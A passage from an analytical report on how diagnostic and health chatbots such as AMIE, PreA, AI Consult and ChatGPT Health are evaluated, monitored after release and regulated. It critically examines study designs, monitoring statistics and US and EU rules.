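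The final diagnoses used to score AMIE weren't fully independent of it, though, because the clinic's doctors could read AMIE's list before they saw the patient. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a doctor's judgement, often that of the doctor who had received the list. If AMIE suggested a viral infection, the doctor agreed and the patient got better, AMIE would be counted as right even if the cause was something else. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, which is what we would expect if this happened. But conditions that need no test may also be easier to diagnose, and the difference wasn't significant.

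### AMIE's plans and the doctors' plans

Panels of three physicians rated AMIE's differential diagnoses and plans, and those of the clinic's doctors, without being told which was which. These are the numbers of cases out of 98 that received one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale:

| | AMIE | Clinic doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 81 | 90 |
| Plan appropriate | 81 | 92 |
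| Plan safe | 91 | 93 |
| Plan practical | 92 | 98 |
| Plan cost-effective | 83 | 95 |

Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only in practicality and cost-effectiveness, and described overall quality as similar. In direct comparisons, the panels rated the two differential diagnoses equal in 67 cases, preferred the doctor's in 18 and AMIE's in 13. They preferred the doctor's plan in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25.

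However, all five rows of the table favour the doctors, and the significance test was strict. The researchers corrected for making five comparisons, which in effect multiplies each p-value by five. The published p-value for appropriateness is 0.1. If that includes the correction, as the value of 1.0 for safety suggests, the uncorrected value was about 0.02. The clinic's doctors may well have written more appropriate plans, but 98 cases were too few to establish this.

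The raters could also often tell whether AMIE or the doctor had written a list or plan. They guessed in 84% of cases and were correct in 59% of all cases, which the paper presents as a sign that the blinding worked. By those figures, they were right about 70% of the time when they guessed. To hide the source, the researchers had cut both lists to the length of the shorter one, usually the doctor's, and used a model to rewrite every plan in the same format. The shortening may have removed some correct diagnoses from AMIE's lists, which would have lowered its ratings.

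The doctors could also examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) argue that these advantages explain AMIE's lower scores for practicality and cost. A doctor who can press on a sore abdomen may be able to rule out a problem for which AMIE would recommend a scan. The explanation is fair, but a text chatbot used at home would lack the same advantages. Google has since tested AMIE on live video, but again only in simulation (Palepu, 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*).

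The doctors could use AMIE's work, so the ratings compare AMIE alone with doctors who may have had its help. The ratings don't show how good the doctors' plans would have been without it.

### Confidence that rose either way

AMIE recorded its working differential and a probability for each diagnosis throughout the chat. In an appendix to the preprint, the researchers used these records to analyze how the differential had developed. They separated the 55 conversations in which AMIE's first diagnosis proved correct from the other 43, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the differential at each turn with the final diagnosis.

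AMIE's list of possible diagnoses was already much more accurate at the first turn in the 55 successful conversations than in the other 43. In the successful conversations, the list improved as the patient answered questions, while in the others its accuracy stayed about the same. But AMIE became more confident in both groups. The probability it gave its leading diagnosis rose and the entropy of its list fell, and its uncertainty didn't differ significantly between the groups.

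Those probabilities would therefore have done little to help a doctor spot the conversations that were going wrong. Zhu and Wu's system had the same fault with simulated patients.

Brodeur and colleagues compare the unsuccessful conversations to premature closure, a doctor's habit of settling on a diagnosis too early. Another possibility is that the missing fact couldn't be learned in a chat. If two diseases can be told apart only by a blood test, even perfect questions won't improve the list. But in that case AMIE's confidence should not have risen, so the increase was a mistake under either explanation.

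The split exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Sorting conversations by their final result guarantees that one group ends well, and easy cases probably start well too. The label "unsuccessful" is also harsh for many of the 43, since 33 of them had the right diagnosis lower on the list. The model that marked each turn belongs to the same family as AMIE, so it may share some of AMIE's errors.

The paper concludes that showing doctors a model's reasoning traces is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The clinic's doctors never saw the traces, mainly because the traces were too long to read before an appointment.

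### Who took part

Patients agreed by phone to take part for 140 of the 1,452 scheduled visits. Of those patients, 114 started a chat and 100 finished, so 6.9% of scheduled visits led to a completed chat. The paper's figure of about 10% of urgent care visits enrolled is consistent with the 140 who agreed.

Of the 14 people who started but didn't finish, seven had technical problems or departed from the study's procedure, and the system failed for five more. The other two had booked for different complaints, but during the chat one turned out to have a concern related to pregnancy and the other a concern about mental health, both of which the study excluded. Even after staff had screened everyone, about one chat in 57 reached a subject that AMIE wasn't supposed to handle. Such subjects would come up much more often in ordinary use of a chatbot.

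Patients also needed English as their primary language and an account on the clinic's website. They had to have a computer because supervision depended on a shared screen, which excluded anyone who had only a phone. Over half of the clinic's urgent visits in that period were by people over 60, while 51% of the participants were under 50. Just over half of the participants reported the highest level of confidence in filling out medical forms. In MedRoundsQA, models were less accurate with less educated simulated patients, so AMIE's results might be worse in a broader group.

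The participants also knew that a doctor was watching. They may have answered more carefully than usual, and they were probably less likely to argue with AMIE about something they had read online. Models often change their answers when users argue with them, and this study hardly tested whether AMIE would.

### What patients and doctors thought

Most patients rated AMIE as polite and good at listening and explaining, and most would use it again. But fewer than half found it honest and trustworthy, and fewer than half were confident that it would keep their information private. Real patients consistently rated AMIE lower on trust than the actors in earlier AMIE studies did.

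The clinic's doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they hadn't had time to read the transcript. In the remaining 44, they found AMIE helpful for preparing in 33 and somewhat unhelpful in 4, and they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25. The usual summary, that doctors found AMIE helpful 75% of the time, is correct for those 44 visits. The 33 helpful visits are about a third of all 98, but the doctors returned no survey for 38 of the others.

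In interviews, ten doctors compared AMIE's transcripts to the work of a third-year medical student. They said that patients arrived better organised and that doctors could spend the visit checking the patient's history instead of collecting it. Some complained that the transcript came at an inconvenient time, which meant they had to prepare for the same patient twice.

Google announced the *Lancet* paper under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), which goes further than this evidence. The ten doctors were those who had seen the most patients in the study, and there was no comparison group of patients who went to their appointments without AMIE. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam had acknowledged in March that, without a controlled comparison, the study can't measure AMIE's effect on care. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president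 of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that larger, independent studies are needed to compare such tools with current care.

### A pre-visit chatbot with a control group

*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in China of PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a specialist visit and writes the specialist a report. The trial assigned 2,138 people at two centres and analysed 2,069 of them.

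| | With PreA, no staff help | Without PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication, out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 |

The specialists spent 29% less time with each patient, but patients found them more attentive. Each patient spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so the total time for the chat and the visit rose from 4.4 to 6.6 minutes. The doctor was present for less than half of those 6.6 minutes. A specialist who sees 40 patients a day would save about 50 minutes.

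The specialists also judged PreA's reports more helpful than the control group's, but this was almost inevitable because the control reports contained only age and sex. A comparison with an ordinary waiting-room questionnaire would have been more useful. PreA's reports also suggested diagnoses and tests, so the trial can't separate the benefit of a better history from that of a suggested diagnosis. Of the 72 doctors who found PreA useful, 56 named history collection among its most valuable features, which suggests the history mattered a good deal.

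A shorter visit is an improvement only if the doctor still gets the diagnosis right, so trials of pre-visit chatbots should measure missed diagnoses as well as the length of visits. The supervisors in Boston worried that doctors might fixate on AMIE's list and stop considering other diagnoses. A specialist with three minutes per patient could be especially prone to this.

The review also mentions Spine-GPT, a chatbot whose users had more complete histories on an 18-item measure. That study was small and not randomized.

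### Checking the doctor's work

Language models can also help after a clinician has taken the history. The largest study of this kind comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool Penda developed with OpenAI. It reads the clinician's notes during the visit and gives a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the clinician should look at a possible safety problem before going on. The patient never talks to the model, and the clinician makes the decision.

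The study compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. The study found that the benefit depended on active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool.

This study provides better evidence of a benefit than the Boston study because it had a comparison group and far more patients. But the physicians judged errors from written notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make their care look better even if it doesn't change how they treat patients. The number of patients who later reported feeling no better did not differ significantly between the groups. Most people with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician does, so that measure would probably miss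 a modest improvement in diagnosis.

AI Consult also depends on the history the clinician takes. If nobody asks how quickly a headache came on, the model has to flag the gap in the notes before the patient leaves.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomized study in which general cardiologists assessed real patients' heart scans and other data with or without AMIE. Specialists then judged the assessments without knowing which had been made with AMIE. The cardiologists worked from data that others had already collected, so the study can show how AMIE's help affects interpretation but not how well AMIE questions patients.

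### Less supervision than in Boston

Having a doctor watch every chat live takes too much of the doctor's time for routine use, since the same doctor could talk to the patient instead. Brodeur and colleagues describe arrangements that take less time. At Alan Health, a physician has to rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. In an earlier simulated study, AMIE took the history but gave the patient no medical advice, and sent its differential diagnosis and plan to a supervising doctor. It did better in this role than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors working under the same rules.

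With Mo, a patient can read and act on a wrong answer before the physician has rated it. The second version of AMIE prevents this by holding back all advice until a doctor has checked it, but someone with a thunderclap headache could be left waiting for a doctor to open the file. The chatbot would need permission to tell such a patient to go to hospital immediately, without a doctor's approval. Nobody in the Boston study needed that advice, so it is still unknown how reliably AMIE would give it to a real patient.

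## Monitoring a diagnostic system after release

In the Boston study, a doctor watched every chat as it happened. Nobody does this for a public chatbot, so its operator can find mistakes only by checking afterwards. Post-deployment monitoring means checking a system's behaviour and patients' outcomes after release. It should catch faults that earlier tests missed, as well as drift, which is a change in performance over time caused by changes in the patients, the practice or the model.

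Monitoring works as a loop, and a public chatbot has trouble at every step.

| Step | What it needs | The difficulty for a public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The whole conversation, the model version and its settings | Health chats are private, and users move between services |
| Sample | A rule for choosing which chats to review | Missed emergencies are a tiny share of all chats |
| Find the outcome | The illness the patient turned out to have | The operator rarely learns it |
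| Compare | A judgement on whether the advice was safe | Doctors disagree, and often no test settles the matter |
| Raise an alarm | A limit set in advance | A rise in a rare error takes a long time to show |
| Correct or withdraw | A fix, a new test and someone with the power to stop the service | People may already have acted on the bad advice |

Monitoring starts with a record of the system's conversations, which takes work to prepare. Brodeur and colleagues report that hospital staff in Boston removed identifying details from every transcript by hand before Google could analyse it. The record also has to include the instructions, search tools and safety filters around the model, since a change to any of them can change the advice. An operator can also store the model's reasoning traces, but these may leave out what decided the answer.

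### Finding out what the patient had

The Boston researchers had nearly ideal conditions for tracking patients' outcomes. All the patients belonged to one clinic and had agreed to let the researchers use their records. Even so, establishing the final diagnoses required a review of each patient's records eight weeks after the appointment, and more than half still had no confirming test.

The records also showed why two patients who finished a chat missed their appointments. One had recovered, and the other was outside Massachusetts, so state law did not allow the planned video visit. Both later saw their doctors and had come to no harm. The operator of a public chatbot would not have known what happened to either patient, and could not have told them apart from someone who had collapsed.

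Even when asked, few users can say what their illness turned out to be. In the SymptomAI study, about 9% of participants reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and many of the others probably never saw a provider.

People who answer a follow-up message may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people to stay at home and 10 of them have an emergency. If 30% of the other 990 answer but only 10% of those 10 do, the operator gets 297 replies from people who had no emergency and one from a person who did. The apparent error rate is about 0.3%, when the true rate is 1%.

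Medical records would provide better evidence. US users can already connect theirs to ChatGPT Health (Pye, 2026, *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*). With users' consent, OpenAI could in principle compare the chatbot's advice with later diagnoses. People who connect their records probably see doctors more often than other users do, so the comparison would be least informative about the users who rely most on the chatbot.

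### When the model changes

After 50 encounters in Boston, AMIE became slow because the research system was short of computing power. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash and expected only a minimal loss of performance. They may be right, but the study was too small to check. With about 49 analysed patients on each model, the margin of error on a difference in top-1 accuracy is about 20 percentage points either way. The published accuracy figures combine the two models. The safety evidence is also weaker for each model alone. No chats were stopped, so the upper limit on the rate of stopped chats is about 6% for each model, based on 50 chats, compared with 3% for all 100 together.

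Tests measure the whole system, so changing the model can invalidate earlier evidence. A new model may ask fewer questions or respond differently to the same instructions. Even a change of settings can matter, as thinking mode did in Feng and colleagues' test of when to answer.

A new model can also make different errors without changing the average. Suppose the old model missed 10 emergencies in a test of 500, all involving chest pain, and the developer added a warning for chest pain. If the new model also misses 10 but they all involve headaches, the warning catches none of them.

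Companies that build on another firm's model have less control over all this. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August 2026 discussion paper in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks, among other things, how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to models they don't own. A sensible precaution is to use a dated version of the model and regularly rerun a fixed set of cases, so that an unannounced change shows up in the answers.

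The study of Verily's assistant is a good template for a fuller re-test because it used a fixed version and preset error limits. Patwardhan and colleagues also give the underlying model's release date, 17 March 2026. The doctors' ratings accounted for much of the cost, but a developer could mostly reuse them, because the urgency of a written case doesn't depend on which model is answering. The tested version missed 28 of the urgent cases, and a new version could miss at most 11 to meet the limit on urgent under-triage.

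Tests with simulated patients won't reveal everything that a new model does with real ones. Arnold & Porter mention "shadow deployment", in which a system runs on live cases without affecting anyone's care. A clinic could run the old and new models side by side this way and have doctors study the cases where the advice differs. But the new model can only read the old model's conversations, and can't ask the patient its own questions unless the patient agrees to a second chat.

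Performance can drift even if the model version stays the same. As the dengue example showed, the reliability of a positive answer depends on how common the disease is. A new infection or a new group of users could also change how reliable the answers are.

### Noticing that missed emergencies have doubled

Suppose a chatbot misses an emergency in 1 of every 1,000 chats, and an update raises this to 2. Doctors review a random sample and can recognise every miss. The number of reviews needed to notice the rise is roughly

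n = [ 1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old rate, 0.001, and p₁ is the new one, 0.002. The 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the rise at 80%. The answer is about 8,000 reviews, or 80 days at 100 reviews a day.

In 8,000 chats, the doctors would expect 8 misses at the old rate and 16 at the new one. The alarm would go off at 13 misses. Because misses come in whole numbers, the chance of a false alarm is about 6%, a little higher than intended.

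If the service handles 100,000 chats a day, the update causes 100 extra missed emergencies a day, or 8,000 before the alarm. If the doctors must also wait eight weeks to learn what each patient had, the alarm comes after about 136 days. Detecting a smaller rise, from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000, would take about 29,000 reviews, which is more than nine months' work.

These figures apply only if the operator already knows the old rate. If the operator also has to estimate that rate from a sample, it needs about 18,500 reviews from before the update and the same number from after it.

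The doctors will probably also overlook some misses. At the old rate, someone reading 100 chats a day would see one every ten days. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. If the doctors overlook half the misses, they need about 16,000 reviews instead of 8,000.

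### Reviewing the riskiest chats first

An operator can avoid most of this work by reviewing chats that are more likely to contain a missed emergency. Suppose a filter flags 5% of chats, for instance because they mention chest pain or a sudden headache, and these contain 80% of the misses. The miss rate among flagged chats is then 16 per 1,000 and doubles to 32 after the update. Doctors need only about 490 reviews, or five days' work, to detect the increase.

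The rate among flagged chats is not the rate for the whole service, so the operator has to weight the two groups:

overall rate = 0.05 × rate in flagged chats + 0.95 × rate in unflagged chats

The greater danger is a rise that the filter doesn't catch. If the update makes the chatbot miss emergencies that people describe in unusual words, the filter may not flag those chats either. The overall rate could double while the rate among flagged chats stayed at 16 per 1,000, and the doctors would see no change.

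The doctors therefore have to review some unflagged chats too, or they would never find faults that occur only there. If they spend 80 reviews a day on flagged chats and 20 on a random sample of the rest, they still notice a doubling of the rate among flagged chats in about six days. They would take about 170 days to notice a doubling of the overall rate that came entirely from unflagged chats.

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, uses such a mixture for the AI coach its clients use between sessions. Scult and colleagues, some of whom work there, report that clinicians prioritize chats with safety events and read more of the low-scoring and unusually long ones. The clinicians also read a random sample of unflagged chats as a baseline.

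### A second model as reviewer

Another way to save doctors' time is to have a second language model, known as a judge, score each transcript on a list of criteria. A judge can process every transcript, which no team of doctors could do.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) collects earlier measurements of how well language-model judges agree with people. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time about which of two chatbot replies was better. When five open models rated answers to 270 medical questions on eight aspects of safety, their agreement with human raters ranged from 68% to 99%. The paper treats it as an open question whether a judge can match clinicians on whether a medical answer is complete. Completeness matters a great deal for a symptom chatbot because the usual danger is that it omits a warning or question.

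High agreement can also mean very little when errors are rare. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Clinicians read 600 random chats without seeing the judge's verdicts and found a risk of suicide or self-harm in 6. The judge flagged those 6 and 5 others, so it agreed with the clinicians on 595 chats (99.2%). A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 594 (99.0%).

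The judge caught all six, which is more informative, but with so few cases its true detection rate could be as low as 54%. Monitoring depends on how often the judge notices a risk that the chatbot has missed, and this sample can't show that because Ash responded properly in all six chats.

The judge and the chatbot have probably learned from much of the same text, so they may well miss the same things, and a description that misleads one could mislead the other. Judges can also favour longer replies and replies from their own model. Using a judge from a different company reduces the bias towards its own model but doesn't remove the other problems.

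Reviewers can't find some errors from the transcript alone. If a woman with a headache never says how fast it came on and the chatbot never asks, the chatbot's advice to rest may look reasonable. A careful judge or doctor would notice the missing question, but neither could tell that she had a haemorrhage. Their agreement would show only that they had read the conversation the same way.

### What monitoring of live systems has found

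The random sample was a small part of the Ash audit. Stamatis and colleagues also ran the judge four times on each of 20,000 real chats. Clinicians reviewed the chats that the judge flagged but Ash's separate safety classifier, which looks for signs of suicide or self-harm, did not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chats sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
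| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The number of flagged chats fell from 576 in September to 224 in December, mostly because the researchers had changed the rule for counting them. In September, a chat counted if it was flagged in at least one of four runs, while in December it needed flags in at least three. Under the December rule, the September figure would have been 258. An operator that changes its monitor has to recalculate the old figures before comparing them with new ones.

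Stamatis and colleagues report the three failures as 0.38% of the 800 flagged chats, but most of those 800 were false alarms or chats the classifier had already caught. Of the 80 chats with a confirmed risk that the classifier had missed, Ash gave no crisis resources in 3 (3.75%). That is still a good record for a second line of defence. All three involved self-harm without suicidal intent, and in one the user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone.

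The paper also uses the 600 random chats to put an upper limit of 0.5% on failures across all chats. For a rare danger, it is more useful to measure failures as a share of the people in danger. Only 1% of those chats contained a risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% across all chats would mean that Ash failed half the people who needed help.

Grow Therapy's reviews of its coaching tool, which had 352,649 conversations, led to specific repairs. Clinicians found that the tool was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the threshold. They also found that it tended to take the client's side in personal conflicts. The company reports that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, but this figure comes from an automated reading of what people typed and doesn't measure how they were doing a week later.

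*MATRI* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a multilingual assistant for maternal health. Reviewers look for missed emergencies, needless escalation, calculation errors and failures to use what the user said earlier. The paper uses these reviews to find faults and doesn't calculate an accuracy rate from them, because clinicians hadn't confirmed the risk labels. This modest aim is probably right for a small team.

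The companies that run the largest public chatbots disclose less about their monitoring. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, OpenAI reports using privacy-preserving automated monitors to track possible factual errors in live health replies. This is useful, but it can miss a wrong diagnosis, because every sentence in a reply about migraine can be true even when the person has a haemorrhage.

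Researchers outside OpenAI have had to ask users for their chats. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The histories contained 15,555 health conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. A Gemini model judged between 20.6% and 26.3% of these conversations high-risk, depending on the country. For questions about symptoms and the care of existing conditions, the high-risk share was 33% to 48%.

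When the judge also had access to what the user had revealed in earlier chats, the overall high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice to fast, for example, is fairly harmless for most healthy adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. A monitor that reads one chat at a time would miss such risks, but reading a person's whole history intrudes further on their privacy.

Surprisingly, newer models did worse. The share of conversations rated high-risk rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. People may have asked harder questions as they came to trust the models, so this isn't a fair comparison. Each conversation also got the score of its worst reply. If every reply had an independent 5% chance of a high-risk rating, 14% of conversations with three replies would count as high-risk, and 34% of those with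 eight. Longer conversations with newer models could therefore produce the same trend.

No clinician checked the ratings. The researchers treat them as a measure of risk because they don't know what happened to the users. One researcher read 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk and found a concrete fault in every one. That makes widespread false alarms less likely, but a reader who already knows the rating tends to find reasons for it.

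### Where US law draws the line

Whether anyone has a legal duty to monitor a chatbot depends first on whether it is a medical device. In US law, software can be a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

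1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from a device or patterns in them.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms and certain test results.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation independently.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance relaxed its approach to the third condition. Software that names one diagnosis instead of a list still fails that condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions remains under FDA oversight because professionals have too little time to check the software's reasoning.

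| What the software does | Position under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses and the reasons for them | Exempt if it meets all four conditions |
| Gives a doctor the only plausible diagnosis | A device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules |
| Alerts a doctor to a possible stroke or sepsis | A device under FDA oversight |
| Gives a patient a list of possible diagnoses | This exemption doesn't apply |

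A patient-facing chatbot can't use the exemption, but that doesn't automatically make it a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't address tools for consumers and patients. Whether such a tool is a device still depends on its intended use, and OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

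The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that the FDA doesn't currently oversee commercial chatbots. The agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none that uses generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. As a result, a product with a narrow, openly medical purpose faces more rules than a general chatbot that answers the same questions for far more people.

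### Who has to watch, and who has to report

In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in use, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. MedTech Dive summarised the more than 100 comments that followed. Device makers wanted the FDA to rely on its existing quality rules. Hospitals and medical groups wanted manufacturers to monitor the devices, and the American Hospital Association noted that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff to do so. When providers commented again in 2026, they still wanted developers to be responsible for safety and performance, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

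The hospitals' concern about resources is reasonable, but they see patients' later diagnoses, which a manufacturer working alone does not. For a device used in a hospital, the two could share the work, with the manufacturer recording versions and errors and the hospital supplying outcomes, but a public chatbot has no hospital to supply them.

Incident reports can partly fill that gap, because they start with a patient who was harmed. The hospital association wants the FDA to add risks specific to AI to its reporting system. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, argued that reports tend to leave out smaller harms, such as extra visits, needless tests and distress.

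Someone has to connect a harm with a chatbot's advice before they can report it. A doctor treating a burst appendix may never ask whether the patient consulted a chatbot, and the patient may not mention it. Reports also don't show how many chats took place, so twenty reports could come from 20,000 chats or 20 million. A news story about chatbots could double the number of reports without any change in the advice. Reports are useful for discovering a new kind of failure but poor at measuring how common it is.

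According to Arnold & Porter, the monitoring options in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper include periodic re-testing, regular review of sampled outputs by clinicians, and checks for drift. A maker could agree with the FDA in advance on planned updates and how to test them, which would avoid a new application for each update. Developers of underlying models could also file confidential information about their models for the FDA to use when it reviews products built on them.

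The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. The detection example suggests caution, because if it takes 80 days of expert review to notice that missed emergencies have doubled, monitoring can't quickly make up for a weak test before release. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that the FDA has been reluctant to make such exchanges in the past, and that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

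None of this is binding. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the agency received hundreds, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

European rules also depend heavily on the maker's stated purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires makers of medical software to collect data on how it performs in use and to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these to as late as August 2028. In Great Britain, stronger surveillance and reporting rules for devices took effect in June 2025 under the national regulator, the MHRA. A general chatbot whose maker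 disclaims any medical purpose can fall outside the device rules in both places. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in the EU, Switzerland or the UK in February 2026, according to Pye.

### Whether the rules should cover public chatbots

The argument for regulating health chatbots as medical devices is that a disclaimer shouldn't outweigh how people use a product. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that the FDA can already act, because it may judge intended use from a product's design and from what the maker knows about how customers use it. OpenAI publishes figures on how many people bring health questions to ChatGPT, so it would have difficulty denying that it knows about this use. *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care* reports that the American Medical Association also wants a technology's function to determine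 its status.

This argument is strong for ChatGPT Health, which has a medical name and reads medical records. It is weaker for a general chatbot, because by the same reasoning a search engine could count as a medical device. A workable rule would need to distinguish services that discuss a particular person's symptoms from those that only provide information. A conversation can move between the two within a few messages, as the FDA recognises in its paper.

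Opponents worry about cost and access. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly calibrated rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment. It wants the FDA to keep to the legal definition of a device. The libertarian magazine *Reason* (2025) argues that regulating mental-health chatbots as medical devices would harm people looking for help. Slow approval could also keep an older model in use after the company has built a safer one.

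The access argument for chatbots depends on whether they help people get the right care. The Oxford trial, which tested models that are now old, found no significant benefit over people's usual sources. The benefit could be larger for someone without a doctor or a reliable website, but so could the harm from bad advice that nobody corrects.

Regulators could also require monitoring without first requiring approval. The FDA is testing a similar approach in a pilot called TEMPO, where companies collect real-world data while exempt from pre-release authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent on the phone. A similar arrangement for symptom chatbots could require the operator to record every model change, have clinicians review a random sample, and follow up users who agree to share their medical records. This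 would cost far less than a trial for every update and would give outsiders a failure rate based on a known number of cases.
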